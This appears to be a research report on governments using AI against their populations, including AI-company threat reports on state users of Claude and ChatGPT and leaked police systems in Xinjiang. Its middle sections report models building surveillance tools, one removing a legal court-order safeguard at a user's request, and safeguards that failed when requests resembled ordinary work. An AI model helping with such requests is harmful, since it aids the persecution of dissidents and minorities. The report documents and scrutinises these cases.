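# Government Use of AI for Surveillance, Censorship and Repression: The Evidence

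## What counts as a government using AI against a population

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch people, suppress what they say and choose whom to question or arrest. During student protests in Delhi in June and July 2026, police parked a van with eight cameras and facial recognition software beside the protest ground. The software compared faces with police databases in real time. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes the van and quotes a student who saw police detain others at a metro station, recognising them from footage by details such as their bags and masks.

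A government uses AI against a population when a state body, or a contractor working for one, uses it to monitor, censor, intimidate or punish people for political, religious or ethnic reasons. Surveillance means gathering and keeping information about people to influence or control them. Censorship means suppressing speech or information, whether officials delete it themselves or require a company to do so. Repression is the broadest of these terms. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, a research review by Earl, Maher and Pan, applies it to actions and policies that make activism and protest harder or riskier, whether or not that is their aim. When a state represses its critics abroad, this is called transnational repression.

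Private companies fall under the definition when they do the state's work. *The party's AI*, a 2025 Australian Strategic Policy Institute study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues, reports that Chinese law requires internet companies to remove banned content, and that the largest of them, including Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms that must follow the same rules. The definition excludes platforms that delete posts under their own rules, without government involvement.

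The definition covers any type of government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state-linked systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It found merged databases, legal gaps and weak oversight under both democratic and autocratic governments. The nonprofit Freedom House still rates the United States "free" in its yearly internet freedom ratings, but the country's standing has fallen, partly because federal authorities carried out mass surveillance of online activists, according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

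Ryan and colleagues distinguish more sharply between regimes, arguing that the harm usually comes from neglect or weak oversight in liberal systems, while in China the state intends it. Sania and colleagues cannot refute this, because they looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it, such as working courts, to later research. Their comparison shows that the same weaknesses occur in both kinds of state, but not that the danger is equal.

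Much digital repression involves no AI. In 2026 Iran imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown Freedom House has recorded (*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, 2026), and a shutdown does not require machine learning. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* covers spyware and the copying of data from seized phones alongside facial recognition. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) points out that AI is not a fundamental component of Pegasus, the best-known spyware.

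### The border with ordinary policing

Police also use these tools to look for murderers and missing children. Governments that deploy facial recognition say they need it to find terrorists and wanted criminals. This is sometimes true, although *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*, from CIVICUS Lens, dismisses the justification. Using a camera van to find a man wanted for robbery is police work, but with a different list of faces, the same van can be used to identify everyone who spoke at last month's rally.

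Rights bodies have tried to define which uses are acceptable. INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, holds that police should use facial recognition only under a specific law that sets out the circumstances of its use clearly enough for residents to foresee them. A United Nations toolkit for police, released in 2024, rules out using the technology to identify or track people protesting peacefully, as Biometric Update reported in *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*.

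A use of AI can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Hungarian lawmakers authorised facial recognition to identify anyone attending a Pride event, with fines for participants and up to a year in prison for organisers. This gave the police a legal basis, but the "crime" was the assembly itself. India has the opposite problem, as it has no dedicated law on facial recognition, Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained*. In two court cases over the Delhi protests, petitioners are asking judges to declare the surveillance unconstitutional and order the data destroyed, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*.

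A system introduced for another purpose can also later be used against a population. Just Security's *The use of biometric technologies for counter terrorism purposes* calls this "function creep", the gradual spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system on its metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues cite reports that, by 2022, police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them.

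Unfair results alone do not amount to repression either. Amsterdam built a model called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, and in tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than other applicants. The city scrapped it after bias audits. The discrimination was an error, and nobody had aimed the model at a group for political reasons. If the city had kept using it after seeing the audits, the case would be much harder to classify.

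### Analytic and generative AI

Analytic AI classifies, matches or predicts. Engineers train a program on many examples with known answers, such as two photographs of the same person or a number plate and its characters, until it gives usable answers on new examples. It outputs a label, a match or a score. Ryan and colleagues call such systems "discriminative" and date their spread to the 2010s.

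Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code. The most important type here is the large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text and then answers questions, translates, summarises or writes programs on request.

The two overlap in use because an LLM can also do analytic work. A police department building an older classifier to find posts critical of a mayor needed thousands of posts that someone had labelled. With an LLM, an officer can describe the category in a sentence and have the model sort the posts. How well the model sorts them depends on the language they are written in. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for reliable monitoring, and that the Chinese state is paying for models that do it better.

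### From collection to action

Both kinds of AI are used for the same sequence of tasks: collecting data, identifying people, sorting and scoring them, writing reports and acting on those reports. None of these tasks is new. The sociologist Jennifer Earl told Scientific American that governments already had plenty of repressive tools before social media.

AI has changed collection less than any other step. Plain-clothes officers once noted who came to a meeting, informers repeated conversations and clerks opened letters. Cameras, phones and social media now produce the raw material without AI, and in Delhi the police also flew drones and hired photographers to walk through the crowd. AI software transcribes and translates speech and reads number plates from video, so an officer can search recordings that nobody would have had time to play back.

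To identify a stranger by face, police used to need an officer who knew the person or a witness who could look through photographs. Facial recognition software converts a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings on file and reports a match when the similarity passes a set threshold. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how US immigration agents do this with a phone app that searches several government databases. Suppose that cameras scan a crowd of 20,000 people, ten of whom are on a watchlist, and that the software finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The police would get about 28 alerts, about 20 of them for the wrong person. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the people on the list.

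A government must then decide who deserves attention. Case officers used to do this from files and hunches, and they could read only so many files. Analytic AI sorts messages by topic or tone and gives people risk scores. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a system that Egypt reportedly deployed to scan Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for 26 categories of content, from defamation of religion to calls for protest.

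A high score of this kind leads authorities to watch a person more closely, and the extra data they collect can look like proof that the score was right. The scoring itself can be simple. In Xinjiang, where police officers enter reports on residents through an app, investigators found that simple fixed rules determined detentions, although advanced image recognition supplied some of the input.

Someone then has to explain the findings to a superior. An analyst used to read the posts, translate the foreign ones and type a summary, which was slow work for educated staff. Generative AI can draft that report in seconds, in the format the office prefers. The LLM developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each described banning accounts they linked to state monitoring.

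The last step is the summons, arrest, deletion or harassment. Officers still deliver summonses and make arrests in person. Deletion is the only one of these actions that AI can carry out alone, and Ryan and colleagues report that Chinese systems scan, flag and remove banned material within seconds. However, their review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors found that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks. In harassment campaigns, generative AI can write the insults that once took many people to write, and it can also make fake videos of the victim.

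Even when a person has to approve the action, the review can be cursory. Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommends people in Gaza as targets. Journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking whether the person was male. But the army says its analysts verify targets against international law and its own directives. Sania and colleagues cite both accounts.

### Five questions for weighing the evidence

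A document about one link in this chain says little about the others. Five questions help to keep the claims apart:

1. Did the state want the system?
2. Did the state buy it, or build it?
3. Was the system running?
4. Did officials use it on identifiable people?
5. Did it change what happened to those people, or what others dared to do?

Suppose an interior ministry asks suppliers for software that finds "agitators" before they gather. A company replies with a brochure that promises, by its own figures, 98 per cent accuracy across ten million faces. The request and the brochure show that the ministry wanted such a system. They don't show whether the ministry signed a contract, whether anyone connected the cameras, whether an officer ever searched for a particular woman, or whether she lost her job or stayed at home the next time people gathered.

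The answer to a later question can be "yes" even when the answer to an earlier one is "no" or unknown. Israel's military and the city of Amsterdam built their systems in-house, so a researcher looking for a purchase contract could have missed both. A witness in court may establish that police used a system on her without knowing who sold it. People may also avoid a march because of a camera that nobody has switched on, so the answer to the second half of the fifth question can be "yes" when the answer to the third is "no". Holding back from lawful speech or protest for fear of being watched is called the chilling effect.

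The Delhi case is fairly strong but incomplete evidence of a government using AI against a population. Inzamam and Kar covered the protests in person, so there is little doubt that the police brought the van to the site, and they describe it as matching faces there. The student's account of the metro station is weaker evidence about the van. An officer holding a printed photograph can recognise a bag without any software, and the account doesn't link any detention to a match by the van. His testimony is mixed evidence of a chilling effect, since he said he "always felt watched" but kept going to the protests.

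### Why the evidence is uneven

Police often surveil protests in secret and without a clear legal basis, according to Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting*. Some of this surveillance comes to light only when prosecutors use the results in court. Even in known cases, it may be unclear what technology was used. Harrison and Wisniak say it is often hard to tell whether AI or a simpler digital tool was involved, and they acknowledge that some of the situations in their paper are hypothetical.

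Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. So do some buyers, because a police force that wants to deter protest benefits when the public believes its cameras record everything. Targets of surveillance are often unable to correct these claims. They run serious risks by reporting what happened to them, especially if they are exiles, and a detained person rarely learns whether the police found them through a tip-off, a phone record or an algorithm.

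Researchers also focus on countries where documents are available. China publishes many tenders and job advertisements, which analysts have learned to interpret. Sania and colleagues chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, so their comparison could not include a country without it, whatever its police were doing. Advocacy groups collect and fund much of the evidence. The Human Rights Foundation, which publishes the newsletter on the Delhi cases, also funded the study by Ryan and colleagues. This involvement influences which governments come under scrutiny first, though it is no reason to discard the findings.

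Public information is incomplete even for famous systems. Sania and colleagues compared six and found reasonably full information about the model and training data only for SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam shut down. Only SlimmeCheck and the British vans had much information about testing.

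## What AI companies have found on their own services

When an official asks ChatGPT to polish a memo about a dissident, the request and the finished text pass through OpenAI's computers. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the maker of Claude, search these records for misuse and ban accounts that break their rules. They describe some of the cases publicly in threat reports, which OpenAI began publishing in February 2024. These reports are among the few sources on what officials ask an LLM to do.

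OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit surveillance with their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) cites the company's ban on communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including by governments that seek to suppress personal freedoms. Anthropic's rules forbid profiling people without their consent. To close an account, investigators only have to show that the user broke a rule, which takes less evidence than showing that the user worked for a state.

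### How a company recognises a state user

A single prompt rarely reveals whether a user works for the secret police, since a student might also ask for help translating a post, fixing a program or setting up a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places such requests in a "gray zone". The company's investigators judge an account by its pattern of behaviour over time to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

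The simplest clues concern location. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so people there connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. In a case that OpenAI named "Peer Review", the users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland office hours and sent requests in the number and variety expected of people typing by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case in which users posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but typed the simplified characters used on the mainland instead of the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong.

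These clues point to a country but not to an employer, since hundreds of millions of people write simplified Chinese and work office hours. To identify a particular office, investigators read what users wrote about themselves and their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the fullest account so far of state surveillance with an LLM, describes a user who told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Other users reveal their line of work through their vocabulary. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who used the terminology of China's public security system to ask for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

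Access to government systems is better evidence of an account's government ties than official jargon, which anyone can imitate. Few people can query a government surveillance database, as one Chinese account did, or have the source code of a state's case-management system, as an Iranian account did.

Investigators also compare prompts with text published elsewhere online. If a sentence from a prompt turns up on X, they can check when the account that posted it was created, read its earlier posts and look for links to known campaigns. Companies also share leads. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has given leads to OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic send identifiers of banned users to other firms.

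Anthropic often gives a low, medium or high confidence rating when it attributes an activity to whoever was behind it, and each rating applies to one specific claim. For instance, the company has low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state security body, carried out an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, but it describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without any such reservation.

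OpenAI tends to use phrases such as "likely originated in" and "consistent with". Its largest case concerns an account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which could mean a serving officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. Neither company states its confidence as a percentage in any of these cases.

### Building surveillance systems

The largest system in the reports is Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, infer secret meetings and match people against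 the national biometric register. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by an LLM.

Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. The component that writes the dossiers originally checked for one, but Claude removed the check at the user's request. The check is now off by default, and the system keeps data indefinitely. This is unusually clear evidence of intent, because the user knew about the legal safeguard and asked Claude to remove it.

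The consultant used Claude to help build the platform, but the intelligence service runs it on its own premises with local models. Claude therefore doesn't write the dossiers, and the ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but left the platform in place. Anthropic doesn't say how many dossiers the service has produced or name anyone it has searched for. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but nothing published connects those cases to Lakana 360.

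Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. The company has high confidence that both were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, partly because they responded to tasks from senior officials. Both units fed information into a central case-management system called "Arman". Each person's file in the system holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

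One of the units belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman. It also analysed the connections between users in a set of 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The organisation claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The tweet count comes from Anthropic's case study; its overview gives the number of posts less precisely, as "hundreds of thousands".

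The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write spying tools. Its main product was a Firefox add-on, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected the identities of social media users. The unit also built tools to unmask users of a messaging service and to find the person behind a phone number, and a fake national identity page to trick people into entering their details. According to Anthropic, the unit released the add-on and one member used it for mass collection. This is stronger evidence of use than in the Malian case, although the company does not report what happened to anyone identified.

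Two smaller Iranian cases are harder to classify. One user, who developed software for Iranian state systems, had Claude design parts of a platform that combined number-plate recognition with intercepting mobile phone identifiers. The same user mapped the membership of a private 244-member Telegram group. Another Iranian built malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country, using tools for getting around censorship as bait. Anthropic names no agency behind this second user, who could be a criminal, but the bait would mostly attract people trying to escape state controls.

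Private vendors build such systems too. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it record each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. The platform sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region into six groups, such as clerical, military and youth, and produced briefings in formal Arabic. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic infers from the briefings that the customers were probably in the Gulf, but it does not identify any government that bought the product. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used the later stages on real targets.

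Most of OpenAI's cases come from an even earlier stage, when someone is pitching or planning a system. The "Peer Review" users asked ChatGPT for sales material on a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. By their description, it searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to demonstrate for human rights in China. They claimed that its findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One account also had ChatGPT correct the tool's code, which usually specified a version of Meta's Llama as the model to use. Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so OpenAI never saw the tool in use and could not verify the users' claims.

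In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people on a list were travelling. The proposal did not define who counted as high-risk. Another user asked for project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built either system.

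In a similar request reported in June 2026, the users with the police vocabulary asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. "Key persons" is an official Chinese term for people on a watchlist. All three requests show only that somebody wanted such a system. They don't establish that the users were police, because a salesman hoping to win a police contract would write much the same prompts.

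### Watching people and writing reports

In the Chinese cases in Anthropic's report, users mostly had Claude do the work of a desk analyst. One account, which Anthropic associates with a city's cyber police, used the programming tool Claude Code to run a monitoring system. The system collected material through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. It also tracked Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", a dissident abroad who republishes protest footage and censored news from China.

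An account linked to the first had Claude write guidance for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for preventing and suppressing unrest. The guidance named ten private citizens for "control". It called for stopping some from filing petitions, summoning some for questioning, and placing others under close watch. This is the most direct link in any of these reports between an LLM's output and action against individuals, but it is uncertain because the user's role is unclear. Anthropic describes the user in one place as a police academy student and in another as a police academic. The list may have gone to officers who acted on it, or it may have been a training exercise. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

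The company judged that the third account belonged to a local state security bureau. Staff used it to produce daily briefings on dissidents and civil society organisations overseas, which described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. They also wrote a manual so that colleagues could repeat the procedure, which suggests that the bureau had made Claude part of its routine. The bureau also asked for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. March organisers usually publish such details, so the information itself was probably harmless, but a security service that asks for it may be planning to send someone there.

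A separate operation wrote restricted briefings for officials as part of "public opinion monitoring", the Chinese term for tracking and managing what people say online. Each day it took 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official language, for example by putting quotation marks around "human rights violations". The briefings listed dissidents, labour and student activists and ethnic minorities as threats to stability, and some recommended measures that only a state could take. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor wrote them for government clients.

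Another group of accounts compiled files on religious figures. Some targets were outside what is usually considered China's population or diaspora, such as Catholic cardinals in other Asian countries and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. Others were Tibetan Buddhists in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, including an instructor at a college affiliated with the movement. The users collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media handles and floor plans of religious buildings. Every file had a section for *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", meaning facts that officials could use to pressure the person.

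Anthropic's overview draws on this case to state that a religious affairs unit once made up of many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The case study describes one operator doing a team's work, but it gives no monthly figure and does not explain how the company knows the unit's former size. The claim may well be true, since Anthropic can count the documents its model produced, but readers cannot check it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats the claim without further evidence.

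Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. The cases fit this description. Chinese security bodies watched Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong and petitioners long before LLMs existed. One consultant built a national interception platform with Claude, so an advantage from AI is plausible, but nobody has measured how long the consultant would have needed without Claude or with a different model.

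### Pressure on critics abroad

In the operation in Syria, a user tried to recruit informants, offering to pay them for information. The user had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without Claude, then had Claude use them to profile people who might be open to an approach because of money troubles, disillusionment or separation from their families. The profiles included whether people still had relatives in Xinjiang, which works as leverage only if the security services there cooperate. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user could not speak, and translated the replies as they came in.

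The aim was to learn about Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army and whom China regards as terrorists. Many states would consider spying on armed units abroad ordinary intelligence work, but two other parts of the operation are harder to defend on that ground. The user located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned to target diaspora journalists, particularly those at the *Uyghur Post*, with networks of fake accounts and mass complaints to platforms. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted money or whether the campaign against the journalists went ahead.

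The fullest description of online harassment comes from the ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province, and other provinces had equivalent teams. The teams reportedly had over 100 tactics, ranging from flooding discussions with irrelevant posts to harassing dissidents' families and damaging their mental health.

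OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for traces of what the user described, and found several:

- **A fake death.** The user wrote that operators had spread a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. The Chinese service of Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and the investigators found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary that August.
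- **A silenced account.** The user claimed that colleagues had filed thousands of complaints against the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, and created dozens of copies of it. In November 2025 the account was under restriction and a search for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.
- **Impostors on a second platform.** The user described fake accounts on Bluesky that posed as leading dissidents. Five accounts in Hui's name had all appeared there on the same day in December 2024.
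- **Published personal details.** The user mentioned a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", with private information about more than 20 dissidents. A site with that name in its logo already existed, and OpenAI had tied it in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network.
- **A sex scandal.** The user wrote that operators had invented stories linking the dissident Wang Dan and two others to a scandal. Posts about the same three people had been circulating on several platforms since about the middle of 2023.

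OpenAI found no independent evidence for the user's most serious claims or for the figure of 300 staff. The user described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, a forged county court document sent to a social media company, and the arrest and questioning of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet. Some of these alleged events took place offline, and only the platforms could confirm others.

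The user's reports on the campaign's effects described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up, but the accounts of Teacher Li, Hui Bo and a third named target were still active at the end of November 2025. In one update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The campaign could still do harm with low engagement, because a threat to someone's family can work even if only that person reads it.

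### What the models refused and what they did

| Case | Refused | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, Lakana 360 | No refusal reported | Software design and engineering, including removal of the court-order check |
| Iran, two security units | Open requests for profiling and propaganda | Many of the requests for surveillance software |
| Iran, malware against residents | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the malware and the fake login pages |
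| China, "stability maintenance" | A weekly report, at first | Guidance naming ten people; daily briefings on critics abroad |
| Syria, recruitment of informants | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiles, recruitment messages and live translation |
| China, profiling requests of October 2025 | No refusal reported | Public information only, without an X account's funders or a petition's organisers |
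| China, "cyber special operations" | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician | Editing of status reports on harassment |
| China, monitoring concept of June 2026 | No refusal reported | About 500 words on storing and managing data, with nothing on how to collect it |
| China, harassment of Teacher Li in 2026 | Personal attacks on him | Work reports and help with automating social media accounts |

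The models tended to refuse when the wording of a request revealed its purpose, and to comply when the request resembled ordinary office work or programming. A web form for a police file needs much the same code as one for a dental practice. But ChatGPT also edited the status reports, whose content was plainly about harassment. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked inconsistently in the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases. In one, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

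A refusal does not necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Nobody can calculate a refusal rate from these cases, because the investigations may have missed users who quit as soon as Claude refused them and users whose requests all looked harmless. The only numerical result, nine refusals out of ten, covers one user's most blatant requests.

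### How much weight the reports can bear

Because the companies choose which cases to publish, their reports can show that certain uses happened but not how often. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI called its Chinese cases of October 2025 a "limited snapshot" and said they appeared to be individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it.

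The detection methods are also more likely to catch users in some countries than in others. VPNs, foreign working hours and official Chinese vocabulary expose users in places where the companies offer no service, but a police analyst in Paris or Delhi with a paid account would trigger none of these signals. The surveillance cases in these reports involve China, Iran, Mali and a vendor with probable customers in the Gulf. No democratic government appears among the users, but this is only weak evidence that democracies do not use the services for surveillance, because the companies were less likely to notice them.

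Other developers have added little on this subject. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea that misused its Gemini model, mainly for hacking. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, concentrates on attackers who hand their work to autonomous AI agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), published after Anthropic's report, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its main target was Ukraine's reputation, not Russian dissidents.

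OpenAI and Anthropic both have something to gain from what they publish. OpenAI presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian states, and has used the same language in submissions to the US government. Its June 2026 report was mainly about Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with Beijing, although it wrote that the public concerns were real and that the campaign had hardly any reach. Anthropic's warning that Claude replaced an engineering workforce would also serve as an advertisement for Claude.

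Some of the published findings run against these interests. Anthropic reported failures of its own safeguards and the use of its product to help build a surveillance platform. It also attributed an influence operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, so the choice of cases does not simply follow American foreign policy.

The companies often depend on what users say about themselves. Like vendors, officers writing status reports have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress their superiors. The claims about 6,388 profiles in Iran, 300 operators in China and embassies receiving the Qianyue tool's reports may therefore be exaggerated. Admissions of failure are more believable, because someone inventing a success story would leave them out. The Chinese user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within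 days, and that the attempt with the forged court document was never completed.

Outsiders can check very little of the surveillance evidence. Neither company publishes full conversations, and Anthropic has good reason not to print the names of the ten people marked for "control". Influence campaigns are easier to examine than a secret file on a Tibetan monk because they leave public traces. When OpenAI accused Russian users in August 2026 of promoting a dubious think tank, journalists had people to ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers presented as affiliated with the think tank said they were not.

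The best reply to these doubts is the independent evidence for parts of the reports, though some of it is more persuasive than the rest. The user who described Jie Lijian's fake death could have read about it, since Voice of America had covered it two years earlier. The campaign against Takaichi is better evidence. The user's status report named a hashtag, which OpenAI found on a few obscure accounts dating from the same weeks. Some of their videos had fewer than five views, so an outsider would probably not have known of the hashtag. One of the X accounts that used it had earlier posted insults against Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, which ties the campaign in Japan to the harassment of Chinese critics.

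In 2023, before the ChatGPT user's reports, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents in the United States through fake accounts, and Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Both accounts describe many of the same methods as the user's reports. Anthropic and OpenAI, working from different records, each found Chinese users who monitored or attacked Teacher Li. The two companies exchange information and read each other's reports, so their findings are not fully independent.

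Among the surveillance systems, S2T is the only case that closely matches outside evidence. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure for an S2T product, which its reporters had found among files leaked from the Colombian military. The functions in the brochure closely resemble what the banned account was building three years later. Anthropic could not confirm the later steps the brochure advertised, such as infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into phones.

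## Leaked files, exposed databases and examined software

Leaks like the one from the Colombian military can reveal things that AI companies never see, such as a supplier's contracts, its source code or the database that police officers search. The best-documented cases come from Chinese companies and police systems. This partly reflects which organisations failed to protect their files, so it is a poor guide to which governments use the most AI.

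### How researchers check a leak

People who leak files usually stay anonymous, so researchers have to judge the files without interviewing the source. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) describes how the Associated Press (AP) checked more than 20,000 leaked emails and a large database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. Reporters looked up phone numbers and compared the material with public information. For example, Chinese company records showed that Landasoft had resold police software made by IBM, which fits what Landasoft staff wrote in the emails.

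The AP also obtained thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounts from a Chinese military contractor. Three outside specialists in Chinese surveillance judged them authentic. An expert's opinion is weaker evidence than a match with a public register, because a good forger knows what such documents look like. Still, forging thousands of consistent pages would take a great deal of work.

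Researchers can test source code more strictly than a memo, which a forger could write convincingly. They can run the program, note its quirks and look for the same quirks in equipment that a government is using. A forger could not produce that match, because it depends on how the country's internet behaves.

Specialists can reverse engineer a finished app, which means taking it apart without the source code. The app contains menus, forms and the instructions that link them, so researchers can learn what officers had to ask and which answers they could choose. The answers officers entered are usually on a server that the researchers cannot reach.

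Programmers also leave unused code in apps. In 2019, Human Rights Watch published a study of a police app that contained code from the facial recognition company Face++, and reported that officers used the code to compare faces with identity photographs. The owner of Face++ objected that the account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work and corrected its report, although the app had another function for matching faces.

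Leaked files also contain nothing later than the day they were copied. The police may have replaced the system since then, or the supplier may have abandoned it before finishing it.

### The police app in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is still the model for studies of this kind. It concerns Xinjiang, where by credible estimates the government was holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central system that gathers data about residents and sends officers instructions, through a phone app, about whom to investigate.

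In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that police in Xinjiang use with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a mass surveillance system. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they rebuilt some of the screens and read the code behind others. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Procurement notices identified the supplier of the IJOP as a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. CETC and the company that developed the app had not answered questions when Human Rights Watch published its findings.

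The app prompted officers to record a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, bank account, vehicle, relatives and activities abroad. They could mark the person as one of 36 types of people who needed special attention, and note whether the person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. The menu for recording where the officer was collecting the information included the option "in political education camps".

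The central system also sent officers on what the app called investigative missions:

| What set off the alert | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household's electricity use was "unusual" | The reason, chosen from a list that included renovation, new appliances and farming |
| The person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner | Why the two did not match, and whether this was suspicious |
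| A phone, identity card or vehicle had gone "off-grid" | Why; for identity cards, the options included hospital, work elsewhere and criminal detention |
| Someone had been abroad "for too long" | The reasons for the trip, contacts abroad and any suspicious content on the person's phone |
| A relative had opened a new phone account | Why the relative had done so, and the person's own bank details, transport and internet tools |
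| Someone had left the area where they were registered to live | Where they had gone, why, and with whom they were spending time |

In each case the officer then had to say whether the police should investigate further. When the app matched someone to an alert, it could tell officers to gather information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. At some checkpoints, equipment also collected identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge.

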